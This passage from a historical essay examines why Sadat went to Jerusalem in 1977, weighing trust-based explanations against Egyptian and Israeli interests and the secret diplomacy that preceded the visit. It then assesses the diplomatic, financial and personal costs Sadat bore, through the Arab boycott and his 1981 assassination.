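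A cleaner comparison would require a gesture that had either the public acceptance of Israel or the personal warmth, but not both, such as a public letter from Cairo accepting Israel or a warm private conversation. The secret talks in Morocco in September 1977 were close to such a conversation, and Israeli officials still laughed at the announcement two months later. But Sadat had sent an envoy to Morocco instead of going himself, and hardly anyone in Israel knew of the meeting.

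The expectations differ more sharply over the longer run. An Israeli who had rightly inferred peaceful intent from Sadat's sacrifices in November 1977 should have held to that conclusion until Egypt did something hostile or gave signs that its aims had changed, because those sacrifices were still a fact a year later. An effect of surprise should fade as the surprise does, unless the two sides keep meeting. On Kelman's account, it should also have given way to fear as soon as the talks turned to actual withdrawals. Trust that came from watching Sadat should have applied only to him, so Israelis might have believed him completely and still have wondered what the next president of Egypt would do.

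## The view that interests and diplomacy made the peace

The costly-signal and contact explanations both assume that mistrust was the main obstacle between Egypt and Israel. The rival view is that by 1977 Egypt could no longer afford the conflict, Israel had much to gain from a separate peace with Egypt, and envoys were already bargaining in secret. On this view, the visit publicised a peace that was coming anyway, and may have left Egypt with worse terms.

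Few writers go so far as to say that interests and diplomacy made the peace. The economic and international pressures on Egypt were considerable, but *Sadat and the Egyptian–Israeli Peace Revisited* (Karawan 1994) found that both Sadat's admirers and his critics explained Egypt's exit from the conflict mostly by his personality and gave those pressures less weight.

### Egypt's reasons to settle

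Sadat went to war in October 1973 without expecting to win. According to Ofer Israeli, who teaches at the Interdisciplinary Center in Herzliya, he fought to break a diplomatic deadlock and draw in the United States. Egypt partly restored Arab pride when its army crossed the Suez Canal, but Israeli troops then surrounded its Third Army. Arab governments concluded that they could not drive Israel out by force alone, even in the best circumstances. Ofer Israeli argues that the war brought about the peace. If so, the visit was a late step in a process that had begun four years earlier.

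Egypt then lost its main supplier of arms. *The Foreign Policy of Anwar Sadat* (Kassem, 2010) describes how the Soviet Union stopped all aid and kept India from supplying spare parts for Egypt's Soviet aircraft. In March 1976 Sadat broke with Moscow and had parliament cancel the two countries' friendship treaty. He turned to Washington, which was already giving Egypt economic aid but had only just agreed in principle to military aid. That spring the authorities arrested and dismissed more than fifty officers after unrest in the army and air force. Sadat therefore had good reason to avoid a fifth war, whatever he thought of Israel.

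Egypt was also short of money. Its non-military debt grew by 37.4 percent in 1976–77, according to MERIP's *Egypt's Debt Problem* (1982). In January 1977 the government cut subsidies, as the United States and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had long urged, and two days of riots followed. Police and rioters fought across the country, and 77 people died in Cairo alone, according to Werr's *Deluge of austerity evokes memories of Egypt's 1977 bread riots*. The government cancelled the price rises on the second day. Kassem calls the riots the most serious popular challenge the regime had ever faced and writes that they left Sadat eager for diplomatic progress that would relieve the burden of defence spending. The CIA's *Egypt-1977* (1977), written the month after the riots, judged that progress in peace talks that year would be critical for Sadat and that troubles at home limited how long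 he could wait.

Richards, in *Egypt's Agriculture in Trouble*, names the state of the economy as a principal factor in Sadat's willingness to address the Knesset. Ismail Fahmy, the foreign minister who resigned over the trip, disagreed. In his memoir, quoted at length in Safty's *Sadat's Negotiations with the United States and Israel* (1991), he pointed out that income from the canal, from oil and from Egyptians working abroad was rising fast. American economic aid had jumped from $371.9 million to $986.6 million in fiscal 1976, well before the visit. Foreign lenders had also helped Egypt after the riots, and the Gulf states alone agreed to lend $1.5 billion. The CIA's *Egypt* (1977), dated 16 September, is subtitled "Financial Outlook Brightens".

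Debt may even have been a reason not to go to Jerusalem. The CIA warned in December 1977 that Egypt needed another $500 million in the first half of 1978 and would face another financial squeeze if Arab support failed to arrive. It thought that support could fail if Egypt's backers decided that Sadat was seeking a separate agreement with Israel. If money had been his main worry, Sadat would have hesitated to offend the governments lending it to him. Egypt's economy explains why he wanted a settlement soon, but not why he went to Jerusalem to seek one.

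### What Israel stood to gain

Israel had never fought a major war against an Arab coalition without Egypt in it, as History News Network's *Forty Years Ago President Sadat Visited Israel* points out. If Egypt left the conflict, the remaining Arab states would be much less dangerous. The 1973 war had shown how much Israel could gain from this. By Ofer Israeli's figures, Israel lost more than 2,500 people, 804 tanks and about $7 billion, equal to a year's national product.

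Begin could also give up land he did not especially want to get Egypt out of the conflict. Stein and Zack (2018) write that he regarded the West Bank as an integral part of the Jewish homeland but did not feel that way about Sinai. The Center for Israel Education published the plan he gave Carter in July 1977 as *Israel's Framework for the Peace-Making Process between Israel and its Neighbors* (2014). In it, Israel offers a "substantial withdrawal" in Sinai as part of a peace treaty with Egypt, but insists on staying on the Golan Heights and refuses to put the West Bank or Gaza under foreign rule. So four months before the visit, Begin was proposing roughly the separate peace that Sadat would reject in the Knesset.

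Sadat may not have known this. In his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1977), Brzezinski told Carter that Begin would explain his plan for final borders but did not want the Arabs to hear of it. "Substantial" also did not mean total, since according to Kassem, Begin would not at that stage consider a complete withdrawal or the removal of Israel's settlements in Sinai, one of which he had chosen for his own retirement.

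Israel still needed to trust Egypt, even though it had an interest in a deal. Giving up Sinai would improve Israel's position only if Egypt stayed out of the next war after regaining it. If Egypt joined that war, Israel would face the same enemy without its buffer. But demilitarising Sinai would reduce that danger, and the two governments had already tried something similar on a smaller scale.

### The agreements of 1974 and 1975

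Henry Kissinger, then the US secretary of state, negotiated both disengagement agreements. Egypt accepted tight limits on its forces east of the canal in the first, in January 1974. It promised not to use force to settle the conflict in the second, in September 1975, and Americans ran an early-warning system in the Mitla and Giddi passes, the main routes through the mountains of western Sinai. The United States promised Israel modern weapons and said it would not press Israel to withdraw from the Golan or the West Bank. It also agreed not to recognise the PLO until the PLO accepted Resolution 242, the 1967 Security Council resolution that Egypt and Israel had both accepted as the basis for a settlement.

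Safty argues that the 1975 promise essentially ended the state of belligerency. If so, Sadat's "no more war" in Jerusalem repeated, in warmer terms, a promise Egypt had signed two years earlier. Israelis could also check that earlier promise against two years of Egyptian behaviour, which is better evidence of intentions than a speech.

Sadat continued to shift his position in private. In 1976, Kassem reports, he became more receptive to an American idea of declaring non-belligerency if Israel withdrew to within 25 kilometres of the border. At his first meeting with Carter, in April 1977, he first said that full peace would have to wait for future generations. Under pressure, he offered it within five years of a settlement and said he was ready to negotiate directly with Israel if the Palestinian question was resolved. In July, Begin rejected the five-year delay and wanted normal relations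 as soon as the two countries signed a treaty. By that summer, on Sinai at least, the two sides disagreed mainly about when peace would begin and how much land Israel would return.

### The secret meeting in Morocco

Begin's government also wanted a channel that did not run through Washington. One went through Romania's president, Nicolae Ceausescu, who was on good terms with both countries. According to the Israel State Archives, Begin told his cabinet on 4 September about a conversation with Ceausescu and a message in which Sadat agreed that Egyptian and Israeli representatives should meet. Ceausescu assured Sadat that Begin was strong and serious about peace.

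Morocco offered another channel. Begin's predecessor, Yitzhak Rabin, had suggested direct talks through King Hassan II in 1976, but Sadat declined. When Dayan asked the king again in 1977, Sadat sent Hassan Tuhami, his deputy prime minister. Dayan reached Rabat in disguise on the evening of 16 September and talked with Tuhami and the king for four hours. The Center for Israel Education has published a translation of a report on the meeting by the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, as *Dayan-Tuhami Meeting on September 16, 1977*.

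Tuhami said Begin must first accept the principle of withdrawal from the occupied territories, which he called a matter of national dignity and of Sadat's survival. Everything else, including guarantees for Israel's security, would then be open to discussion. Tuhami also thought Sadat could not shake Begin's hand while a single Israeli soldier remained on occupied land. The king corrected him, saying Begin's personal commitment to talks based on withdrawal would be enough.

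Dayan did not give that commitment. He said he was only Begin's emissary and could not tell whether Begin would agree: "Maybe yes. Maybe not." But he asked what would happen to the settlements in the far south if Israel retreated, and whether Israelis could go on living there as foreigners under Egyptian sovereignty. The two men agreed to exchange draft treaties and meet again in two weeks, but they did not meet until December, after Sadat's visit.

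### Whether Dayan promised Sinai

Tuhami seems to have come home with a different impression. Kassem writes that Tuhami wrongly told Sadat that Dayan had accepted Egypt's terms, and that Sadat may have decided to go to Jerusalem because of this. Messages from Sadat may also have been garbled. The king had remarked that it was sometimes hard to know when Tuhami was quoting Sadat and when he was giving his own opinions.

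Some Israelis support a version of Tuhami's story. David Kimche, then a senior Mossad officer involved in the contacts with Morocco, later wrote that Dayan gave Tuhami a three-line handwritten note offering to return the whole of Sinai for a peace treaty, open borders and normal relations. General Avraham Tamir also claimed that Dayan made such an offer. Golda Meir said in 1978 that Sadat had come because Israel had promised him Sinai. Dayan rejected her claim that July in a talk to Foreign Ministry officials, which the Israel State Archives' *Part 1. Renewing talks with Egypt, crisis and invitation to Camp David* summarises. His assistant, Elyakim Rubinstein, also denied that Dayan made any clear offer.

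Kassem sides with Dayan, mainly because Sadat never mentions such a promise in the available records of the diplomacy that followed. This is a good argument, since Sadat spent much of 1978 complaining about Israel's terms for Sinai and would have found a written promise very useful. The Mossad report doesn't mention a note either, though its writer might have left out something so sensitive. Dayan's question about the southern settlements suggests a middle possibility. He may have hinted that Egypt could have sovereignty over Sinai if the settlers stayed, and Tuhami may have missed the condition.

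Sadat's belief matters more than Dayan's exact words. In September his envoy had demanded a commitment to withdrawal before any meeting with Begin, but in November Sadat met Begin without a public commitment. If he thought Begin had privately accepted the principle of withdrawal, he expected to recover Sinai and was taking a much smaller risk than it appeared. If he knew that Begin had promised nothing, he had dropped his main condition, and the visit was a bigger concession than most Israelis could have realised.

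If Sadat expected to get Sinai, the visit would also have been weaker evidence of peaceful intent, because even a hostile Egypt would have had a strong reason to make it if it thought the land was already on offer. Unlike the Israeli public, which knew nothing about the Rabat meeting, Begin and Dayan knew what Tuhami had asked for and could take this into account.

### The US-Soviet statement

On 1 October 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union, as joint chairs of the Geneva conference, issued a statement of principles for reconvening it. They called for representatives of the Palestinian people to take part and named Israeli withdrawal from territory occupied in 1967 as a key issue. Israel flatly rejected the statement the next day, as JTA's *U.S.-Soviet Joint Declaration* reported.

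History News Network counts the joint US-Soviet statement among Sadat's reasons for seeking direct talks. He had spent years getting the Soviet Union out of Egypt and now saw Carter inviting it back into the negotiations. Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador to Israel, joked after the visit that the statement had perhaps helped bring Sadat to Jerusalem.

Karawan doubts that the US-Soviet statement led Sadat to seek a direct deal with Israel. Sadat privately told American officials that the statement was "a brilliant maneuver" for putting pressure on Syria. It also lost most of its force within days, when the United States and Israel jointly declared that nobody had to accept the US-Soviet text to attend the Geneva conference (Carter, *Geneva Peace Conference on the Middle East*, 1977). Tuhami had met Dayan two weeks before the text appeared, so it cannot have started the search for a direct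 deal.

Syria probably gave Sadat a better reason to avoid Geneva. It wanted a single Arab delegation to negotiate on every front, so that Egypt could not recover Sinai until Syria was satisfied too. Egypt and Israel both wanted separate talks for each country. Sadat did not have to trust Begin to recognize that, on this question, his interests were closer to Begin's than to Assad's.

### The asset Sadat gave away

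Some Egyptian critics accept that Egypt needed a settlement but think the visit was a poor way to get one. When Sadat told Fahmy in Romania on 28 October that he was thinking of speaking to the Knesset, Fahmy objected that the trip would give away whatever bargaining leverage Egypt had left. Egypt could not take Sinai by force and had broken with Moscow. It could still offer to recognize Israel, but it could make that concession only once.

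Safty sees the visit as the last in a series of such mistakes. During the talks on the first disengagement agreement, Kissinger had told the Israelis that Egypt could not accept fewer than 250 tanks east of the canal. Sadat offered to keep 30, and later to remove even those as a gesture of goodwill. He had not consulted his chief of staff, General Gamasy, who wept. According to Fahmy, Sadat told the Americans in August 1977 that he agreed with Israel's reading of Resolution 242, under which Israel did not have to leave all the occupied territory.

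To explain why this was dangerous, Safty cites Jeffrey Rubin and Bert Brown's review of almost a thousand psychological studies. They concluded that in unequal negotiations the stronger party tends to exploit the weaker, which tends to submit unless it can form a coalition. Sadat had given up his coalitions, first with the Soviet Union and then with the Arab states. In December Begin offered to return Sinai but keep Israeli settlements and airfields there. Safty argues that Begin knew Egypt would refuse, and planned to remove the settlements later in exchange for Egyptian concessions on the West Bank. Three months after the visit, Sadat had not obtained even a joint declaration of principles.

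Kassem, who is more sympathetic to Sadat, agrees that he was naive to expect Begin to match the gesture. Kassem thinks Sadat should have learned from earlier Israeli governments, which accepted concessions without making any in return.

Whether Egypt lost by this depends on what else it could have got in return for recognition. Safty's alternative is Geneva, where Carter hoped that the Arabs, the Soviets and the Americans could press Israel together. But Safty also quotes Carter telling Fahmy on 21 September that major pressure on Israel would be "personal political suicide". If Carter meant it, holding recognition back for Geneva might have gained Egypt very little. The criticism is more persuasive about the Palestinians, since their claims depended on Egypt's leverage and Begin did not intend to satisfy them without it.

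The lost-leverage criticism also fits poorly with the idea that peace was coming anyway. Egypt did not need much leverage to get Sinai back if Israel was ready to return it out of self-interest. And if recognition was as valuable as Fahmy believed, giving it up was the kind of sacrifice the cost explanation relies on. Fahmy argued that the sacrifice changed nothing. In a 1979 interview, quoted in Indiana University Press's *Expanded Endnotes Chapter 1*, he said that the Israelis could not risk their security for "a psychological effect", and that he did not believe politicians became psychiatrists.

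### Why secret talks might not have been enough

Dayan told Tuhami that the government and the Knesset would have to approve whatever Begin decided, which gave Tuhami a practical reason to doubt that a deal could stay private. A private promise made in Rabat could not reassure Israeli voters, who would have to accept the loss of Sinai without knowing why their government now trusted Egypt. History News Network argues that Sadat understood how much public opinion matters in a parliamentary democracy and went to Jerusalem to win over Israelis and Americans.

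Sadat could have kept negotiating in private. On 6 November, three days before his announcement, Israeli officials were planning for Dayan to meet Tuhami in Bucharest. If the main terms were nearly settled, finishing the talks there would have been much safer. Sadat may have been impatient, but his choice of the Knesset suggests he thought private diplomacy could not get him what he needed.

The other reply to the interests view is that Egypt's and Israel's interests had changed little for years without producing a treaty. Egypt had wanted Sinai back since 1967, and Sadat had made offers before the 1973 war. *Why Egypt Needs Peace Now*, a magazine article written after that war, describes heavy debt, shortages, inflation and a president calling for a "period of peace". The CIA (1976) found similar strains but no immediate threat to Sadat other than assassination or another heart attack. Israel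 would have benefited from Egypt's leaving the conflict at any time since 1948.

Conditions in both countries had changed by 1977, though. Rabin's Labour government had wanted to keep Sharm el-Sheikh, at the southern tip of Sinai, and a belt of settlements in the north. Begin cared more about the West Bank, and Tuhami told Dayan that Sadat had not trusted Rabin's government but did trust Begin's. Egypt had also broken with Moscow and gone through the riots. Sadat refused direct talks in 1976 and agreed to them in September 1977, so at least part of his change of policy came before his visit to Jerusalem.

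### Evidence that would separate the two views

One test of whether interests or reassurance made the peace is when Israel became willing to return all of Sinai. If interests did, Israel should have been willing before 9 November, rather than only afterwards as reassurance would imply. In July Begin offered a substantial withdrawal to a border that the two sides would negotiate. Kassem, relying on Dayan's memoir, writes that Begin and Sadat privately agreed during the visit that Egypt would regain sovereignty over the whole peninsula. Begin's December plan accepted the old border but left the settlements and airfields in place.

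The visit seems to have caused this movement, but Begin may have held something back in July, as negotiators do. Sadat also gave him a reason to concede more that did not depend on trust. The Israel State Archives' *Israel and Egypt open peace talks in Marrakesh, December 1977* records that Sadat offered to demilitarise Sinai east of the passes and to declare the Straits of Tiran, Israel's sea route to the south, an international waterway. Israeli cabinet papers would support the interests view if they showed that ministers had accepted a full withdrawal before the announcement, and the reassurance view if they showed that ministers accepted it later and gave Sadat's sincerity as their reason.

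The most useful Egyptian document would be Tuhami's report to Sadat after Rabat. It could show whether Sadat thought he had already been given Sinai, but Egypt's state papers were still closed when Kassem wrote in 2010.

The two views also imply different bargaining after the visit. If Israelis had come to trust Egypt, voters should have become more willing to give up Sinai, and the government should have relaxed its demands for airfields and early-warning stations without asking for much in return. If interests produced the peace, Israel should have made each of these concessions only in exchange for a matching guarantee, American money and weapons, or more freedom to act in the West Bank.

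## What the visit cost Sadat and Egypt

An Israeli official deciding in November 1977 whether to believe Sadat could consider only what Sadat had already lost and what he was plainly putting at risk. People who call the visit costly usually point to Egypt's suspension from the Arab League and Sadat's murder, but both came after the peace treaty of March 1979 and so cannot have influenced that decision.

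### Losses before Sadat landed

Sadat's first losses were two of his own ministers. Kassem writes that Ismail Fahmy, the foreign minister, removed the passage about the Knesset from the printed text of Sadat's 9 November speech, so Sadat had to improvise it. Fahmy then tried to play down the offer in the Egyptian press as hyperbole. Sadat considered this a betrayal and accepted his resignation at once. He named Mohamed Riad, the minister of state, to replace Fahmy, but Riad resigned too.

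Fahmy later explained that he had expected the trip to harm Egypt's security, damage its relations with other Arab countries and destroy its leadership of the Arab world. Memoirs tend to make their authors look far-sighted, but Fahmy resigned before most of this could happen, so at least one person close to Sadat did expect the trip to do Egypt serious harm.

Losing two ministers embarrassed Sadat but did not threaten his position. An Egyptian president appointed and dismissed ministers as he pleased, and parliament had never formally disapproved of a president's foreign policy. The army could have removed him, but General Gamasy, by then the defence minister, supported him in public. This weakens the argument, based on Bowen's work, that Sadat proved his sincerity by defying powerful groups at home. He defied his diplomats but kept the officers' support, although he could not have been certain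 of it beforehand because there had been unrest in the army the year before.

In talks in Damascus on 16 November, Assad could not talk Sadat out of the trip to Jerusalem, and Sadat could not convince Assad that it was part of the preparations for the Geneva peace conference. Syria declared the day of his arrival in Israel a day of national mourning. By the second day of the visit, Libya had broken off relations with Egypt and Iraq had cancelled its ceremonies for the Muslim holiday in protest. King Hussein of Jordan criticised Sadat indirectly for acting alone. Only Morocco, Tunisia, Sudan and Oman openly supported him.

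The Saudis were also annoyed. Sadat had been in Riyadh just before the announcement and had told them nothing, and they thought he had split the Arabs shortly before the planned Geneva conference. Saudi displeasure could cost Egypt much more than Libya's because Saudi Arabia was paying many of Egypt's bills.

Sadat was also risking his life, and Israelis could see that at the time. In 1951 a Palestinian gunman had shot and killed King Abdullah of Jordan, Hussein's grandfather, at the Al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem. Abdullah had been negotiating secretly with Israel. Sadat, who had negotiated in public, prayed in the same mosque on 20 November 1977.

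### The weeks after the visit

Egyptians did not punish Sadat when he came home. On 29 November The Daily Telegraph's *As-Sadat Keeps in Front* (1977) reported that the army and the people had acclaimed him. Kassem writes that millions of Egyptians cheered him on, though his source is an American analysis dated 20 November, when Sadat was still in Jerusalem. Crowds are uncertain evidence of public opinion in a country without free elections, because the government can bring people out and discourage others from objecting. But the enthusiasm seems to have lasted, since hundreds of thousands of people welcomed Sadat back from the Camp David summit ten months later.

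Egyptian crowds cheered the visit, so it hurt Sadat less than he may have feared. If the cheering was sincere, it gave Israelis some reason to trust Egypt as well as Sadat. A public that celebrates the prospect of peace is less likely to support another war, whoever is president.

Sadat invited Israel, the United States and the Arab parties to the conflict, including the PLO, to a conference in Cairo in mid-December, but none of the Arab parties attended. Syria, Libya, Algeria, Iraq and South Yemen instead met with the PLO in Tripoli, the Libyan capital, from 2 to 5 December to condemn him. Sadat broke off relations with all five states in response.

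Sadat imposed part of this cost on Egypt himself. He could have ignored the Tripoli meeting, whose other penalties were slight. The participants stripped him of the presidency of the Confederation of Arab Republics, a union that existed mostly on paper, and moved its headquarters from Cairo to Tripoli. Kassem thinks that these gestures did Egypt no real harm and that Syria's hostility was short-sighted, because it made a separate peace more likely. With fewer Arab partners, Sadat had less to lose by settling with Israel alone.

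The break cost Egypt little money for almost a year after the visit, because the Arab governments that punished Sadat were mostly ones that had not been funding him. The CIA noted the following October that Iraq, Libya and Algeria, the three oil producers at Tripoli, were giving Egypt no financial support. The governments that had been funding Egypt held back from punishing Sadat. Saudi Arabia decided for the time being that it would have more influence over him by supporting him than by opposing him.

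Israelis followed the quarrel closely. On 6 December Israeli radio reported that Begin had said in London that Israel was sorry Egypt had been forced to break relations with five Arab countries. The Foreign Ministry called the quarrel an internal matter of the Arab world. The day before, an interviewer had asked Begin whether he was indignant at threatening remarks by Sadat on British television, and Begin replied that "we must not forget what is happening in Tripoli". He was apparently willing to attribute Sadat's harsh language to pressure from other Arabs.

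The same radio report's political correspondent wrote of an unofficial belief in Jerusalem that Sadat would now work towards a settlement between Israel and Egypt. Sadat's isolation made his signal more convincing but also weakened his bargaining position. Israelis who held this belief could think he was sincere and also conclude that he needed an agreement badly, which gave them less reason to make concessions.

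### Baghdad and the treaty

The wider Arab penalties came only after Sadat signed the Camp David accords in September 1978. This time even Morocco, Sudan, Tunisia and Oman stayed silent, and King Hassan of Morocco would not endorse the accords when Sadat stopped there on the way home. Arab leaders held their first major summit without Egypt in Baghdad from 2 to 5 November to agree on a response.

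At the summit, Arab states warned that if Sadat signed a treaty and exchanged ambassadors with Israel, they would suspend Egypt from the Arab League, move the League's headquarters out of Cairo, and boycott Egyptian firms that dealt with Israelis. According to Kassem, they also offered Egypt $50 billion over ten years if he renounced Camp David. Sadat refused to meet the delegation that brought the offer to Cairo.

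Kassem calls the summit a total victory for the radical governments. The CIA (1978) considered it a compromise, because Saudi Arabia and other moderates had blocked a complete break and the communiqué did not openly condemn Sadat. The agency judged the damage to him "mostly symbolic" and expected Arab money to continue. NZPA-Reuter's *Moderation shows in Bagdad line* likewise reported that the sanctions were unlikely to hurt Egypt's economy much. These judgements were reasonable that week, but the Saudis' position soon hardened.

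Egypt and Israel signed the treaty on 26 March 1979. The next day, ministers from eighteen Arab states and the PLO met in Baghdad to apply the sanctions. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* mentions the "harsh rhetoric" of Arafat and of Saddam Hussein, then a senior figure in Iraq's ruling party. After five days of hard bargaining, the ministers went beyond the November plan. They banned all economic and financial aid to Egypt, withheld deposits from its banks and imposed an oil embargo, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Egypt boycott 'minimum'*. Palestinian officials were still dissatisfied because they had wanted sanctions on the United States as well. Only about two weeks earlier, Saudi princes had assured American envoys that Saudi Arabia would not end its aid programmes in Egypt.

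The Arab League suspended Egypt until 1989 and moved its headquarters to Tunis. Every Arab ambassador except those of Sudan, Oman and Somalia left Cairo. The Organisation of the Islamic Conference also suspended Egypt. African governments helped to defeat an attempt to suspend it from the Non-Aligned Movement, which instead put it on probation for eighteen months. Sadat made matters worse by calling his Arab critics "scarecrows" and comparing them unfavourably with the Israelis.

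Scholars disagree about how isolated Egypt was. Podeh and Winckler (2002), in *The Boycott That Never Was*, argue that the boycott was largely formal and that most Arab states went on dealing with Egypt when it suited them. Their best example is Iraq, which had led the campaign against Sadat. After Iraq went to war with Iran in September 1980, it needed ammunition for its Soviet-made weapons, and Egypt had plenty. On 31 March 1981, two years to the day after the Baghdad ministers agreed on their sanctions, Sadat announced an arms deal with Iraq through a third party. Egypt eventually became Iraq's third-largest supplier, after the Soviet Union and France.

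The economist Paul Sullivan finds that most Arab countries broke the embargo within a few years, and that Saudi Arabia did so almost as soon as it agreed to it. Podeh and Winckler suggest that both sides had reasons to exaggerate Egypt's isolation. Arab leaders could use it to show their loyalty to the Palestinians, while Egypt could use it to ask Western governments for more money.

This evidence shows that the boycott was milder in practice than on paper, but it is a weaker guide to what Sadat risked. Nobody in 1977 could have counted on a war with Iran to make Iraq, Egypt's chief accuser, buy from Egypt again. Sadat's sincerity should be judged by the losses he had reason to expect, even if luck later reduced them.

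### Money lost and gained

Arab aid to Egypt had begun as payment for staying in the conflict with Israel. At the Khartoum summit in August 1967, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya promised Egypt $260 million a year until it had overcome the results of that year's war (*Economic Relations between Egypt and the Gulf Oil States, 1967-2000*, Middle East Quarterly, 2006). Any Egyptian president could have foreseen that going to Jerusalem would put this money at risk.

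Arab aid to Egypt grew with the price of oil. The CIA calculated that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait gave Egypt $4.6 billion in economic aid from the end of the 1973 war to the beginning of 1978, or about $1.1 billion a year. Saudi Arabia also paid for many of Egypt's weapons and kept $600 million on deposit at Egypt's central bank. According to MERIP, Arab loans declined after 1977 and fell much faster after Camp David and the treaty.

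Some of what Egypt gained in return had little to do with the visit.

| Item | Amount | Connection with the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi and Kuwaiti economic aid | About $1.1 billion a year from late 1973 to the end of 1977 | At risk from the visit; banned after the treaty |
| Arab offer to Egypt for renouncing Camp David | $50 billion over ten years | Refused in November 1978 |
| Earnings sent home by Egyptians abroad | About $1.5 billion in 1977 | At risk, but the ministers in Baghdad did not target ordinary workers |
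| US economic aid | $986.6 million in fiscal 1976; $1.1 billion a year by 1982 | Mostly in place before the visit |
| US military aid | $1 billion worth of weapons in 1979; $1.3 billion a year from 1983 | Followed the treaty |
| Oil from the Sinai wells Israel held | 1.6 million tonnes a year, with a maximum of 2.5 million | Returned under the treaty |
| Suez Canal tolls | Already coming in | Followed the 1974 disengagement; the canal reopened in 1975 |

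Most of the American economic aid to Egypt, the benefit people most often credit to the peace, predates the visit. After six years of high inflation, the $1.1 billion for 1982 was worth less than the 1976 sum. The treaty may have kept Congress from cutting this aid. The large new American contribution was military, and it replaced weapons that Egypt could no longer get from Moscow or buy with Saudi money.

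The Sinai oil did not make up for the lost Arab aid by itself. At $30 a barrel, roughly the price in 1980, 1.6 million tonnes would bring in about $350 million a year before costs. The Suez Canal was already open, so its tolls were not a gain from the visit, though peace made it less likely that another war would close it.

Egyptians working abroad probably mattered more to the economy than any of these. In October 1978 the CIA estimated that as many as 1.4 million Egyptians, a tenth of the labour force, worked in neighbouring Arab countries. Their earnings equalled 70 percent of Egypt's income from goods exports. Expelling them would have hurt Egypt badly, but it would also have left their hosts short of teachers, builders and officials. Arab states had less leverage through trade, since they bought only a tenth of Egypt's exports and supplied 3 percent of its imports. More than half of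 Egypt's foreign visitors were Arabs, but the CIA expected tourists arriving through Israel to make up for any loss.

Egypt did not become poorer overall. Kassem cites figures showing that its economy grew by more than 8 percent in 1979, the sixth straight year of growth above 7 percent. Sadat had replaced several Arab donors with the United States, with little interruption in aid, and had also recovered some oil. But in November 1977 he could not have known that the exchange would work. The United States had not promised to compensate him for lost Arab aid, and Alterman writes that Sadat took his riskiest option without being able to foresee how large the rewards would be.

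The $50 billion offer is harder to assess. At $5 billion a year, it was more than four times what Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had been giving, and Arab governments might never have paid it all. Kassem's source for it is Mohamed Heikal, an Egyptian journalist who had become one of Sadat's sharpest critics. If the offer was genuine, though, Sadat's refusal even to discuss it gave Israelis much better evidence about him than anything he had lost in 1977. If Egypt had gone to Jerusalem only for publicity, or to get American pressure on Israel, it could then have taken the money and gone back to the Arab side.

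### The arrests and the assassination

Inside Egypt, opposition to the peace came mainly from the left and from Islamists such as the Muslim Brotherhood, who thought Sadat had abandoned the Palestinians. He had helped create part of this opposition early in his presidency by giving Islamists more freedom, hoping they would support him against the followers of his predecessor, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

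Israeli policy then made the peace harder to defend. Israel kept building settlements in the West Bank and formally annexed East Jerusalem in July 1980, and Sadat suspended the talks on Palestinian self-rule. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear reactor three days after Begin had met Sadat at Sharm el-Sheikh. Sadat had known nothing about the raid, but the timing made him look like an accomplice. Critics could also say that by taking Egypt out of the conflict he had left Israel free to attack other Arabs, and Kassem thinks the criticism had some merit.

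In September 1981 Sadat ordered the arrest of thousands of critics from across Egyptian politics. On 6 October, gunmen led by an army lieutenant, Khalid al-Islambouli, shot him dead at a military parade in Cairo marking the 1973 crossing of the Suez Canal.

Sadat's killers had several grievances, so his murder cannot be attributed to the visit alone. Islambouli gave his interrogators three reasons: Egypt's laws did not follow Islam, Sadat had made peace with the Jews, and he had arrested and humiliated Muslim religious leaders. Islambouli's brother was among those the police had detained in September, which helps to explain why the attack came within weeks of the arrests rather than soon after the visit or the treaty.

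The group's ideas also suggest that the peace was not the main motive. Its chief thinker, Muhammad Abd al-Salam Faraj, argued in his pamphlet *The Neglected Duty* that Muslims must first overthrow rulers who failed to govern by Islamic law. He put the liberation of Jerusalem second, because a victory under such rulers would only strengthen them. By this reasoning, Sadat would have been a target even if he had not made peace with Israel. Another Islamist group had tried to overthrow him in April 1974, when he was still the hero of the October war.

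Still, Islambouli did name the peace as a motive, and it probably made it easier to find recruits and convince them that Sadat had betrayed Islam. It also contributed indirectly, since many of the people Sadat arrested in September were critics of the treaty. The peace seems to have raised the chance of his murder and been one motive for it, but the demand for an Islamic state and the arrests probably mattered at least as much. The visit itself, as distinct from the treaty and Sadat's later conduct, played a still smaller part.

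Sadat's death also tested whether the peace would outlive him, which his sacrifices could not show. When he died in October 1981, Israel still held part of Sinai and was due to leave the following April. It left on time, and Sadat's successor, Mubarak, kept the treaty.

### Sadat's reputation since

Alterman wrote in 1998 that some praised Sadat as a prophet and others cursed him as a traitor. He thought Egyptians often argued about Sadat as a safe way to argue about current leaders, corruption or the peace process. If so, their verdicts are a poor guide to what Sadat lost.

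American politicians have been less divided. In December 2018 President Trump signed a law awarding Sadat the Congressional Gold Medal, one of the highest civilian honours Congress can give. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, presented it to Sadat's son Gamal at the Capitol on 18 November 2026, the day before the 49th anniversary of the landing in Israel. The Jerusalem Post's *Anwar Sadat receives Congressional Gold Medal over Israel-Egypt peace deal* reports that about 250 guests attended and calls Sadat the first Arab leader to receive the medal.

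The speakers treated his death as a consequence of making peace. According to the Egyptian newspaper Youm7 (2026), Egypt's foreign minister, Badr Abdelatty, said that Sadat had understood that peace in the region would be incomplete without a solution for the Palestinians, and that he had lost his life because of his position. Israel National News' *Anwar Sadat's son* (2026) quotes Gamal Sadat as saying before the ceremony that his father "knew it was going to come at a cost".

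A son's memory after almost fifty years is weak evidence of what Sadat expected in 1977, although the danger was so obvious that he can hardly have missed it. The commemorations also treat the visit, the treaty and the assassination as a single sacrifice, which is natural at a ceremony but makes the consequences of going to Jerusalem look worse and more certain than they were when Sadat boarded the plane.

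### The price Israelis could see

When Sadat left Israel on 21 November, he had lost two ministers and Egypt's relations with Libya, and had quarrelled publicly with Syria. He still had his army, Saudi money and Egypt's seat in the Arab League. His losses were fairly small compared with what followed, but he had also put the rest at risk. Fahmy had foreseen that risk, and any Israeli who read a newspaper could understand it.

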